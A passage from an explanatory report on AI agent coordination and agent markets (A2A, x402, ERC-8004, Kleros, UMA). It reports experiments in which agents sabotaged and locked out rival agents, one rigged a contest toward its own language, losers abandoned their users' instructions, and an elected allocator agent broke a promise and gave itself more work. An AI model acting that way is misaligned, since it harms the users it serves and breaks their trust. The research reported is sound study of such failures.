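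| Who decides, and what the agents know | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Team with no help | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team with a shared charter, no lead | 81% | 58% |
| The same, plus a definition of value | 100% | 59% |
| Team that knows the release manager's priorities, no lead | 97% | 67% |
| The same, plus an instruction to drop the last change | 83% | 95% |
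| Team with a lead, the priorities and that instruction | 95% | 96% |

Putting an agent in charge without guidance made the results worse. The agents did better when they knew the release manager's priorities, whether or not one of them was in charge. Setting priorities is a central decision, but the manager can make it once, in advance, without reading the agents' messages or controlling the test machine.

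The charter left more to the agents. It told them to treat the four changes as one release and rank them by value per minute of testing. An extra rule defined value by what would happen to each user if their change missed the deadline. Opus 5 agents could work out a good order from this, but Sonnet 5 agents could not. The versions with the manager's priorities ran only four or five times per scenario, so small differences between them mean little.

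In the last setting, personal assistants place a group order or make a booking together. In one scenario, four colleagues share a food budget, and one, who has celiac disease, has asked for two gluten-free side dishes so that the others can have full meals. Coordinators honoured such requests about twice as often as teams did. In almost every completed team order, the agent that placed it had been sent the request or already knew of it, but that agent had seen the request when it ordered in only 47% to 67% of cases, because agents were placing orders before reading their messages.

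Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders to test possible remedies. With Opus 5, 45.5% succeeded on a plain rerun. Letting only a lead check out made almost no difference, with 47.4% succeeding. When software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% succeeded, even though the check involved no judgment about whose dinner mattered more.

### When everyone responds to the same news

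Even well-informed agents can block each other. *DPBench* (2026) uses the classic puzzle of philosophers at a round table who each need two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat. Randomness, different instructions or an agreement on different roles can break the deadlock.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) studies a similar problem with two servers. Nine agents each have a job to run before a deadline. Server A can take six jobs and server B two, so the group could finish eight. Server A has just recovered from a failure, and every agent sees evidence that it works again.

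Four of the five models then sent nearly every job to A, finished about six and left B idle. An agent that expects the other eight to choose A has a 6-in-9 chance of a place there but is certain of one at B. But all nine had the same information and could not see each other's choices, so any reason for one to switch applied to all of them. If each agent independently chose A with 74% probability, the group would finish 7.40 jobs on average.

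Ezaki and colleagues next gave each agent a random number without explaining what it was for. Giving the agents different numbers raised the average from 6.00 jobs to 7.25 with GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5.04 to 7.25 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When all nine agents received the same number, the averages were only 5.12 and 5.50, respectively. Claude Haiku 5.5 did not use the numbers until it had a rule that agents with a number below 0.22 should use B and the rest should use A, after which it averaged 7.46.

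So a group can recover most of the lost capacity without anyone assigning jobs. Reaching eight reliably would require assigned roles or another round of choices. Ezaki and colleagues suggest a coordinating AI for this but also propose testing it against a simple scheduling program, which might do as well. The crowding did no harm when only six jobs were waiting or when agents had a second chance before the deadline.

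### Giving one agent responsibility or power

A team can neglect a problem even when all its members want the same thing. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues had a manager agent and eight coding agents build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 a patient.

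Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's, missing about 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 or less with the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program or to fix a danger they had found outside their own part. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but for much less of it in a second program, which recommended news articles.

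Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coder that it was responsible for safety. Naming one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, usually worked better. Combining a lead with a safety specification that the manager wrote and shared worked most reliably. The specification alone had a modest and inconsistent effect. In the clinic, though, shared instructions were enough, probably because each agent had a patient to book. In the sepsis program, no agent's part included the safety of the whole program. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

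Giving an agent power over a resource has a drawback when that agent also wants the resource. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) simulated worlds of six agents each, using GPT and DeepSeek models. Each agent began with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day plus a little for every action, and stopped permanently when it ran out. Only three paid tasks were available each day. In six worlds, the agents elected an allocator to hand out the tasks. In six others, they held the same elections, but the winner had no power and software assigned the tasks at random.

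Worlds with a real allocator had 2.67 fewer days on which tasks went unassigned, and the longest time any agent went without work was 4.17 days instead of 5.67. But inequality in work and energy was 0.085 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and allocators gave themselves more of the work. Players in the social-dilemma experiments also voted for their mediators, but those mediators had to follow a published rule, whereas an allocator could favour anyone. Candidates traded tasks for votes. One promised a supporter a task, but after winning gave all three tasks to others, and later admitted breaking the promise.

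The protection against long exclusion may be fragile. In a variant where agents could not run out of energy, the longest time without work was 3.75 days longer than in matched worlds with an ordinary allocator.

A coordinator with nothing to gain can still serve its users badly. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models that each served several people at once. Nearly all of them followed instructions less accurately when users' requests conflicted. Claude Sonnet 5's score for keeping one user's secrets from another fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds of conversation. The best model at scheduling meetings succeeded only 80.1% of the time. Yang and colleagues conclude that an agent needs an explicit rule for conflicts between users, or it may favour whoever sounds most assertive.

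### Allocating a resource and judging a dispute

A coordinator decides who gets something next, which is different from judging whether someone has broken an obligation and what the consequences should be. If three buyers want an exclusive licence to a dataset, a coordinator can choose among them without finding that anyone did wrong. If the winner then complains about duplicate records, someone has to act as judge and interpret the contract, and one side will lose money.

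These experiments are mostly about the coordinator's job, and their scoring assumes that the researchers know the value of every outcome. Their users were also candid. Rosa volunteered that her work could wait until Friday, but a user competing with strangers for a limited budget would soon learn to call everything urgent. Allocation rules can partly address this problem. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents came closer to the designer's intended result under rules that make honesty the best strategy. A judge has no such rule to rely on when a buyer and seller give different accounts of a finished trade, and a coordinator's skill in ranking honest requests is poor evidence that it can tell which of the two is lying.

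*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) provides more direct evidence about judging. It found that advanced models with access to public information closely matched the final rulings in prediction market disputes. Those disputes concerned public events, though, and a model can look up much less about a private dataset.

The results apply better to preventing disputes. Users will have less to complain about if their agents read their messages before buying, or know in advance whose job takes priority. The sepsis experiment also suggests that a market should make somebody responsible for acting on signs of fraud, because agents that each handle one trade may all leave it to others.

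Some conflicts are hard to place in either category. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three agents had instructions to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. None knew about the others at first, and they soon began to sabotage each other's work and lock each other out. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, and in several of these the agents agreed to hold a contest for the fastest version. The agent writing in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. It won, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. The agents had allocated the program among themselves, but they had no judge to decide whether their users had to accept the result.

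## Open protocols and on-chain reputation: Agent2Agent, x402 and ERC-8004

The agents in those experiments knew from the start whom they were working with. Agents that belong to strangers have to find each other, agree on a job, pay for it and decide whom to trust. Three open protocols each cover part of this. Agent2Agent lets agents describe themselves and exchange work, x402 moves money between them, and ERC-8004 keeps public records of who they are and how they have behaved. Anyone can use these protocols without a platform's permission, which also makes it easy to flood them with fake customers and reviews. The first large studies traced most of the payments and ratings to groups of linked accounts.

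### Central helpers in earlier designs

Computer scientists were designing rules for agents to give each other work long before language models. In the Contract Net, which Reid Smith published in 1980, a computer with a job announces it to the others. Those that can do the job send bids, and the first computer picks a winner. Any computer can hand out one job and bid for another, so none is permanently in charge. But Smith designed this for computers working together on one problem, such as interpreting data from many sensors, so none would gain from a false bid.

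Announcing every job to everyone becomes impractical in a large network. KQML, a language for messages between agents that American researchers developed in the early 1990s, therefore added facilitators, which were agents that kept track of who offered what and could recommend a provider or pass on a request. FIPA, a standards body founded in 1996, put a management system on every platform, which listed the agents there and could suspend or shut them down. FIPA also described a directory where agents could advertise services, but warned that the directory could not guarantee that the advertisements were true. These designs relied on central helpers to identify and match agents, but did little to help a buyer whose supplier had lied.

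### What Agent2Agent specifies

Google introduced Agent2Agent, or A2A, in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after open-source software. Version 1.0 followed in April 2026, and more than 150 organisations support the protocol, according to Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*. The dataset trade would go like this:

1. The seller publishes an agent card, a file at a standard address on its website. The card gives the agent's name, a description, its web address, its skills, and the kinds of input and output it can handle.
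2. The buyer's agent reads the card and sends a message describing the data it wants.
3. The seller's agent opens a task, which moves through states such as "submitted", "working" and "completed". The two agents can exchange more messages along the way, for example about which country the customers should come from.
4. The seller's agent sends the file and marks the task as completed.

The seller writes its own card and decides when the task is complete. A2A has no step in which anyone else checks that the 10,000 customers exist.

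*Towards Multi-Agent Economies* (Vaziry, Rodriguez Garzon and Küpper, 2025) points out that A2A also lacks a way to pay and a trusted database where an agent could find agents it doesn't know and look up their reputations. An agent can read another agent's card if it knows the website. Otherwise it needs a registry, whose operator can decide which agents to list. One such registry, on the Agentverse platform, had more than 36,000 agents in early 2026.

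Vaziry and colleagues propose putting the cards on a blockchain instead, where nobody could remove or alter another agent's entry. They would have agents pay each other through x402, and suggest that an agent's payment history could serve as its reputation, since an agent that others keep paying is probably trustworthy. That would work only if the payments came from real customers.

### One x402 payment, step by step

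The web has long had a status code, 402, that means "Payment Required", but browsers and websites hardly ever used it. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, built x402 around it. Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required* traces a payment for a small tool that counts how often each word appears in a text:

1. The buyer's agent asks the server to run the tool, without attaching a payment.
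2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms. It wants 1,100 units of USDC, a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar, at a particular address. A unit is a millionth of a dollar, so the price is $0.0011.
3. The buyer's agent signs an authorization that states the payer, the recipient, the amount and an expiry time. It also contains a one-time number, so that nobody can use the signature twice. The agent then repeats its request with the authorization attached.
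4. The server checks the signature, either by itself or through a facilitator. In x402, this is a service that passes payments on to the blockchain.
5. The facilitator submits the authorization and pays the transaction fee. The smart contract that controls USDC then moves the money.
6. The server returns the word counts and a receipt.

The foundation simulated the fifth step, but Polygon's *How it works* describes the same order for real payments. The signature fixes the amount and the recipient, so a facilitator can refuse to pass on a payment but can't redirect it. The signature shows only that someone with the wallet's key approved the payment, not whether the principal wanted the purchase. Google's payment mandates address that question.

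The standard x402 payment is "irreversible once executed", according to the protocol's documentation, so a buyer gets a refund only if the seller sends a new payment. The documentation leaves escrow to a future version, but an extension called x402r already adds it. A smart contract holds the money while the buyer can still ask for a refund. An arbiter handles contested cases, so making the payment reversible means choosing someone to judge disputes.

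The buyer pays before it sees the goods, which hardly matters at $0.0011 a call, since an agent that gets a bad word count can stop using that tool. But if the dataset seller took its full price in one x402 payment, it would still gain 4 by keeping the money and sending nothing.

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) found that 99.6% of the value moved through x402 was in USDC, a token issued by a central company, Circle. Circle can block an address from sending or receiving USDC. This could stop a cheating seller from spending its earnings, but wouldn't return them to the buyer.

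### How much of the trade is real

In October 2026, *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that the analytics firm Chainalysis had counted more than 138 million payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed. The number of payments is a poor measure of trade, because one person can control both the payer and the recipient, and the facilitator pays the transaction fee.

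In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments made on Base between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. The payments totalled $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each. Many of the usual signs of fake trading could not distinguish it from real activity, because real agents also pay small, identical amounts at regular intervals. The researchers instead grouped wallets that appeared to be linked, mainly because their first funds came from the same source. They then checked whether each payment reached anyone outside the payer's group.

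| Where the money went | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a completely closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| To another wallet in the payer's group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| To someone outside any group the researchers could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves in November 2025, then stopped within two seconds of each other. In another group, a funder put in 10,000 USDC and gave 337 wallets 40 or 50 USDC each. These wallets made 31.6 million payments to one hub and none to an outside seller. The hub took in $415,765 and sent 98% of it back to the funder.

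Ling and colleagues classify only the first row of the table as fictitious. A company that holds wallets for its customers could produce the pattern in the second row, but such payments still aren't evidence of trade between independent agents. At most $20.3 million was not provably fictitious, and only $187,861 demonstrably went from outside a seller's own group to a service in Coinbase's public catalogue. The real figure is somewhere between these two amounts and can't be determined from the blockchain alone.

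Hodge, of the analytics firm TRM Labs, tried to estimate how much of the trade involves AI agents. He began with $52.7 million in payments on three blockchains since May 2025. After he removed self-payments, bulk transfers from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, $25.6 million remained. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like the work of agents. The method assumes that agents pay varying amounts, so it misses any agent that keeps buying one service at a fixed price.

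Even the headline payment count may have stopped growing. *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) dates Chainalysis's count to the end of September. If that date is right and both counts define a payment the same way, Base added fewer than 2 million payments in the three months after Ling and colleagues stopped counting. *PayPal Gains a Governing Board Seat at x402 Foundation* (EconoTimes) gives a similar total for the year to 1 July, which would fit with continued growth.

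### Who runs x402

Coinbase gave the protocol to a new x402 Foundation, which began work in July 2026 under the Linux Foundation (2026). It started with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Google, Amazon Web Services, Stripe, Circle and Coinbase. Its governing board controls the budget and oversees the business side, while a separate committee handles technical matters. PayPal joined the board in November 2026. Companies that already dominate online payments therefore have a large say in the foundation's spending, though anyone can contribute to the technical work.

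The foundation doesn't process payments, so the facilitators that relay them have more direct power over a particular trade. Anyone can run a facilitator, but Ling and colleagues found that one relayed 63.5% of the payments on Base and another relayed 67.7% on the Solana blockchain. A facilitator that large can observe most of the payments on its network. It could also refuse to serve an agent, which would then need to find a seller that used a different facilitator.

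Coinbase's catalogue is the main place where agents look for services that accept x402. Its 25,163 listings on Base directed payments to only 811 recipients, of which 249 had ever earned at least $10. When researchers contacted the 910 websites in the catalogue, about half still replied with a request for payment.

### The three registries of ERC-8004

x402 can pay a stranger but gives no reason to trust one. ERC-8004, which went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, is meant to fill this gap with three public registries. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, explain how they work:

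- The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file stored elsewhere. The file describes the agent and lists the services it offers and where to reach them.
- The reputation registry stores ratings. Anyone can rate an agent except its owner and the operators it has authorised. A rating consists of a number and up to two labels, such as "uptime". The reviewer can withdraw it later but can't delete it.
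- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might repeat the job with a stake at risk, verify a cryptographic proof, or rely on a secure chip.

The owner of an agent's identity token can sell it, and the agent's ratings transfer with it. Someone hiring the agent therefore can't assume that its current operator earned those ratings.

ERC-8004's designers intended ratings for small jobs and validation for large ones. But when Xiong and colleagues stopped collecting data on 13 May 2026, nobody had put a validation registry into use on any of the three blockchains they studied, so an agent considering an expensive purchase had only the ratings to rely on.

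The researchers found 173,473 registered agents:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
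| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 12,000 agents had a valid file that listed a service. The paper's abstract calls these services "live", but the count in the body includes any service an agent declares, so the number that work may be lower. Some empty registrations are innocent, because some people reserve a name before they build anything and some platforms register agents in bulk for their users. One account on Base received 6,975 identities and transferred all but 66 to other addresses.

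More recent counts suggest that the registry has filled up with entries that have no readable card. ASPERN's *Counterparty check*, a page on a small tracking site, showed 620,765 registrations, of which 201,488 had a readable card. On a later visit, after 28 October 2026, ASPERN showed 1,684,273 registrations and 206,180 readable cards, an increase of more than a million registrations but fewer than 5,000 readable cards. Ten addresses had written 38% of all the ratings.

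### What a good name costs

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybils by tracing where each reviewer's wallet got its first money and flagging reviewers with a common source. This method can also flag honest reviewers. Ling and colleagues warn that shared funding never proves shared control, because a platform may fund wallets for many unrelated customers. The true share of Sybils could therefore be lower than the table shows.

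Other evidence points to automated reviews. The largest groups of reviewers moved from agent to agent, leaving the same few scores and labels. One reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 ratings. On each of the three blockchains, at least 98.7% of ratings came with no evidence that the reviewer had ever paid the agent or given it a task.

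Ratings are also hard to compare. Under the same label, one reviewer can score an agent out of 5 and another out of 100, and some people use the score field to record its revenue in dollars.

The registry can calculate an agent's average rating, but one reviewer can move that average almost anywhere because the contract accepts enormous numbers. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single new rating of

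(n + 1)τ − nm

changes the average to τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring it down to 0.

Capping ratings at 100 makes this only slightly harder. Raising an average of n ratings from m to τ then takes n(τ − m)/(100 − τ) perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 needs ten more to reach 90, which would cost less than 3 cents on Base. For the typical agent in the study, a single rating was enough. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times the cost of that rating.

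Anyone who requests an average rating from the ERC-8004 contract must specify whose ratings to include. The designers didn't expect buyers to trust an average of all ratings, and they expected other services to work out which reviewers are reliable. Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist. If most agents came to rely on one such service, it would resemble the judge in the Champagne model, whose records determined who could trade.

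### Why false identities are hard to stop

In the 2002 paper that gave the Sybil attack its name, John Douceur of Microsoft Research argued that such attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under unrealistic conditions. A computer on a network receives only messages, so it can't directly determine whether two names belong to two people or one. Without an authority to certify identities, the computer can test each name itself or rely on other participants to vouch for that name.

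A direct test requires the holder of each name to do something that takes effort, such as solving a hard puzzle. A cheat with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 1,000 participants. Making the puzzle harder shuts out the weakest participants before it stops the cheat. The test also has to reach everyone at the same time, or the cheat can solve one puzzle after another and collect as many names as it likes.

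Vouching has a similar weakness. If a network accepts any identity that three existing members recommend, a cheat who controls three fake members can use them to admit any number of others.

So a network without a central authority can limit false identities only if its members have roughly equal resources and test newcomers at the same time. ERC-8004 meets neither condition. Anyone can join at any time, and the only test for a reviewer is a small transaction fee.

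Designers have since proposed several remedies. This is roughly what each would mean for someone who wanted 1,000 false reviewers:

| Remedy | Cost of 1,000 false reviewers | Whom the registry has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A $10 stake for each reviewer | $10,000 tied up, and lost only if someone proves the fraud | Whoever judges the dispute |
| Proof that each reviewer made a $6 purchase | The same $6 spent 1,000 times, plus small fees | Whoever decides that buyer and seller are independent |
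| A personhood credential for each reviewer | 1,000 people willing to lend theirs | The issuer of the credentials |

Stakes don't need a central issuer, because a smart contract can hold the deposits. Douceur's argument still applies, since a cheat with 1,000 times as much money can have 1,000 times as many reviewers. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reviewers should lose their stake after a successful dispute. Somebody, whether a company or an on-chain court, then has to decide which reviews are false.

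Proof of payment would exclude reviewers who have never bought anything, and Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring it or something similar. Proof of payment needs no issuer either, but the x402 data show that a seller could easily get around it. A seller can pay itself from one wallet, post a review, and use the same money again from the next wallet. The group that started with 10,000 USDC moved more than $400,000 through its hub this way.

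A commission would make false purchases more expensive. If a marketplace kept 5% of every sale, each false purchase of a $6 dataset would cost the seller $0.30, and 1,000 would cost $300. But honest sellers would also pay the commission, and the marketplace would gain a central role. Xiong and colleagues instead propose that all wallets with a common source of funds share a limited amount of influence. A cheat could respond by funding its wallets from many sources, and an honest reviewer could lose influence because strangers funded their wallets through the same platform.

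Personhood credentials bring back a central issuer. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues described them in 2024 as digital credentials that prove the holder is a real person without revealing who. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one. Cryptography lets the holder use it on different websites without anyone linking the visits. A registry could then count only one review of each agent per person, however many agents and wallets that person controls.

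The cryptography can keep the issuer from tracking people, but the issuer still decides who gets a credential. Someone without the right documents may be unable to post a review, and a corrupt issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist. Using several issuers would make each one less powerful, but a person could collect a credential from each, so five issuers would allow up to five reviews per person.

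Certified names for agents also depend on an issuer. In November 2026 the Linux Foundation accepted the Agent Name Service project, which aims to give agents verifiable identities and help others find them. Vaziry and colleagues describe an earlier proposal of the same name that relied on a central system to issue certificates. A certificate can show which company runs an agent, and so whom to sue, but it doesn't stop one person from setting up several companies.

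## Juries of token holders: Kleros and UMA

Somebody has to decide which reviewers lose their stakes and whether duplicate records entitle the dataset's buyer to a refund. Kleros and UMA, two blockchain systems, leave such decisions to their token holders. Traders then have to trust the token holders as a group rather than any particular judge.

### How a Kleros jury decides a case

Kleros has run on the Ethereum blockchain since 2019. Lesaege, George and Ast (2021), in *Kleros Long Paper*, describe its procedure, which would work like this if the dataset's buyer and seller had named Kleros in their escrow contract:

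1. One side raises a dispute, and the contract sends it to a specialized court that both sides chose in advance. The contract can require each side to deposit the jurors' fees and later refund the winner.
2. Kleros draws jurors at random from people who have staked its token, PNK, in that court. Someone with twice the stake is twice as likely to get each seat.
3. The jurors read the evidence and the court's written policy. Each submits a vote in sealed form, so that the others can't copy it, and opens it after voting ends.
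4. The option with the most votes wins, and the escrow contract pays the seller or refunds the buyer.
5. The loser can appeal to a jury with twice as many seats plus one. A jury of 3 is followed by juries of 7, 15 and 31, and the fees rise with the number of jurors.
6. After the last appeal, jurors who voted against the final ruling lose part of their stake. Jurors in the same round who voted for it share that money and the fees.

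Drawing jurors by stake protects the court against Sybil attacks, because a thousand wallets with one token each together have the same chance of being drawn as one wallet with a thousand. It also lets one person fill several seats. In an example from *Kleros Short Paper* (Lesaege, Ast and George, 2019), one token holder gets two of the five seats.

Later appeals can move to a more general court, where an attacker would have to bribe more people but the jurors may know less about the subject. Under the policy of the General Court, the highest court, jurors should uphold the lower court's ruling if they lack the skills to judge the case and see no sign of an attack.

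### Why an honest vote can pay

Kleros relies on an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. He asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if they could not communicate, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. In 2014 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, proposed using such obvious answers to establish facts. Token holders would vote in secret on a question such as whether it had rained in Paris. Those in the majority would gain 10% of their tokens, and the rest would lose 10%. Voters who couldn't coordinate a lie would do best to tell the truth, because they would expect the others to tell it too.

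Suppose three jurors hear the dataset case and the buyer deserves a refund. Each juror has a fee of 5 to gain and a deposit of 10 to lose. If there is no appeal, one juror's payoffs are:

| | Other two vote "refund" | Other two vote "pay the seller" |
|---|---|---|
| Juror votes "refund" | 5 | −10 |
| Juror votes "pay the seller" | −10 | 5 |

A juror who expects the other two to be honest is better off by 15 if it is honest too, so honesty is an equilibrium. But three votes for the seller are also an equilibrium, because the payoffs depend only on agreement. A comment in the Ethereum research forum thread *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros* points out that a juror with a good argument for the less obvious answer still earns more by voting as the others probably will.

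Appeals weaken this pressure because the final ruling determines who gets paid. If two jurors wrongly back the seller and a larger jury overturns them, the juror who voted for the refund collects all three fees and both lost deposits, a total of 35. Jurors therefore have to predict what a later jury would decide, and they can't copy its members' votes because those jurors haven't been chosen yet.

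Reading the evidence takes effort, so jurors may be tempted to guess. Lesaege and colleagues calculate what each approach earns when the other jurors are honest:

- Honest: (f + D)(1 − (1 − p)^M) − D − e
- Lazy: (t/p)(f + D)(1 − (1 − p)^M) − D

Here f is the fee per juror, D the deposit, M the number of jurors and e the cost of the effort of reading the evidence. A juror who reads the evidence picks the winning side with probability p, and one who doesn't picks it with probability t. If e is 2, p is 0.9 and t is 0.5 (a coin toss), a juror who reads the evidence earns about 3.0 on average, and one who doesn't loses about 1.7.

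The result changes if one side usually wins. If sellers win 80% of cases, a juror who always backs the seller earns about 3.3 without reading anything, more than an honest juror earns. A deposit above 13 would make reading pay better again, but honest jurors would also lose more when they made a mistake. Kleros is studying penalties that depend on how clear a case is.

In 2020, *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* noted that nobody had studied how often Kleros juries are right, so the idea that jurors converge on the truth "remains conjecture".

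### A bribe that costs nothing when it works

A briber has to offer more than 15 to buy a vote for the seller from a juror who expects the other two to be honest. The buyer can then appeal, and the briber has to win over at least 4 of the next 7 jurors, then 8 of 15 and 16 of 31 in further appeals.

In 2015 Buterin described a cheaper method, the "p plus epsilon" attack. The attacker promises to pay 16 to any juror who votes for the seller, but only if the final ruling goes to the buyer. The payoffs become:

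| | Other two vote "refund" | Other two vote "pay the seller" |
|---|---|---|
| Juror votes "refund" | 5 | −10 |
| Juror votes "pay the seller" | −10 + 16 = 6 | 5 |

Voting for the seller now pays each juror more, however the other two vote. If all three jurors realize this, they all vote for the seller. The seller then wins, so the condition for the bribe isn't met and the attacker pays nothing. The name refers to the size of the bribe, which is slightly more (epsilon) than what a juror gives up (p) by voting against the majority.

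The attack has some weaknesses. Jurors have to believe that the attacker can pay, so the attacker may need to lock up the money. Covering all 56 seats in juries of 3, 7, 15 and 31 would take 56 × 16, or 896. A juror who expects an appeal to succeed could earn 35 as the only honest member of the first jury, and would turn down any bribe below 45. Jurors could also accept the bribe only some of the time, so that the attack sometimes fails and the attacker has to pay. Kleros tested users' reactions to such an attack in a pilot called Doges on Trial.

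Lesaege and colleagues also argue that a corrupt ruling by the General Court would reduce the value of PNK, which every juror holds. That protects the court only if jurors care more about the token's price than about the bribe, and a juror who holds few tokens bears little of the loss.

### What Kleros has decided so far

By about the start of 2024, Kleros had resolved more than 2,000 disputes by its own count, or slightly more than one a day. Kleros (2025) announced that a new version, still in testing, reached 100 cases in September 2025.

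Many of the disputes are about curated lists, public lists whose entries have to follow set rules. An entry might name the project that controls a blockchain address. In its yearly update, Kleros (2026) counts 508 disputes in its Curation Court, 235 of them in 2025. *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) also mentions escrow, insurance and token listings.

Consumer complaints are closer to the disputes that a market of AI agents would produce. Kleros has handled nearly 120 of them for Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, and nearly 15 for the consumer protection office of Junín, a city in Argentina. It also took on three consumer and neighbourhood disputes in a pilot supported by the Supreme Court of Mendoza province.

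Human jurors are slow and expensive compared with software. *Accord* (Schuh, 2026), a design for similar juries on the Solana blockchain, gives the example of a dispute over a $2,000 freelance job, in which three jurors cost $15 and take about four days. That is reasonable for a $2,000 job, but if the dataset trade's figures were in dollars, the jury would cost more than twice the $6 of value the trade creates.

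### UMA and the Ukraine mineral deal

UMA saves money by holding a vote only if somebody objects. It is an "optimistic" oracle, which means that it accepts a claim unless someone challenges it. The betting site Polymarket uses it to decide who has won a bet:

1. Someone proposes an outcome and puts up a bond, which was $750 in March 2025 according to cryptonewz (2025).
2. Anyone can challenge the proposal by posting a bond of their own. Fortune (2024) gave the time limit as two hours.
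3. If nobody does, the proposed outcome stands.
4. If somebody does, holders of the UMA token vote, and each token counts.

In March 2025 Polymarket had a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with US President Donald Trump before April. There was no official agreement, but the price of a "yes" bet, which reflects its estimated chance of winning, rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, and the market resolved as "yes".

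CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* reported that one person allegedly cast 5 million tokens from three wallets, about 25% of the votes. That isn't a majority, so other holders must also have voted "yes". Some may have misread the question, and others may have voted the way they expected a large holder to vote.

Polymarket said the market had resolved too soon but denied that this was a "market failure" and refused refunds. cryptonewz reported that Polymarket promised clearer rules. In August 2025 UMA began letting only an approved list of proposers submit outcomes for Polymarket's markets. This makes premature proposals less likely, but it gives more power to whoever controls the list and leaves large token holders with as many votes as before.

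A random jury would have given that holder less influence. Someone with 25% of the stake has a 16% chance of getting at least two of three seats, but only about a 0.1% chance of getting a majority of 31. If someone holds most of the stake, however, a larger jury makes them more likely to win a majority. Accord limits individual influence further by giving each juror at most one seat and one equal vote, though one person can still hold several accounts.

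### Courts for AI agents

Circle, the issuer of USDC, wants to settle disputes over work done by AI agents. Its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, outlined the plan in an interview published on 17 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes*, AI jurors or arbitrators would work alongside human arbitrators on Circle's Arc blockchain and decide whether to release a payment. The plan includes staking. Allaire did not say the service was available yet.

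Circle already offers agents wallets and a marketplace for paid services, and it can block an address from using USDC. If it also chose the judges, one company would be involved in matching buyers with sellers, holding funds, judging disputes and enforcing rulings.

*RFC: Procedure Manifests* (2026), a request for comments on an Ethereum forum, would instead have the two agents choose their judge before they trade. They would sign a "procedure manifest" containing:

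- the requirements for the work, broken down into items that a language model can mark as met or unmet
- the exact models and prompts, how many times each model runs, and how to combine the results
- the evidence each side may submit
- who wins if the answer is unclear
- how to divide the money after each possible ruling

The manifest would fill a gap in the escrow standard ERC-8183, which doesn't specify how its evaluator should decide. A language model is cheap to run, so either agent could test the work before delivering or rejecting it. The proposal compares this arrangement to a Roman procedure in which a magistrate wrote down the question, a default rule and the name of a private judge whom both sides accepted.

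A reader soon noticed that the first draft did not say whether to use the mean or the median of a model's confidence ratings. In the draft's example, three models each judged the work five times and rated their confidence each time, and a default rule applied if confidence was below 0.7. If a model's five ratings on one requirement were 0.99, 0.99, 0.69, 0.69 and 0.69, the mean would be 0.81 and the median 0.69, so the default rule would apply only if the median was used. With the same verdicts from every model, one choice released the money and the other refunded it.

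Version 0.0.2, from September 2026, therefore ignores confidence, treats any split between the judges as unresolved, and applies the default rule. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and err independently, they will all be wrong in only 0.1% of cases, but they will disagree in 27%, and the default will decide those. If the default is a refund, a buyer can win by persuading just one judge.

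### How reliable AI judges are

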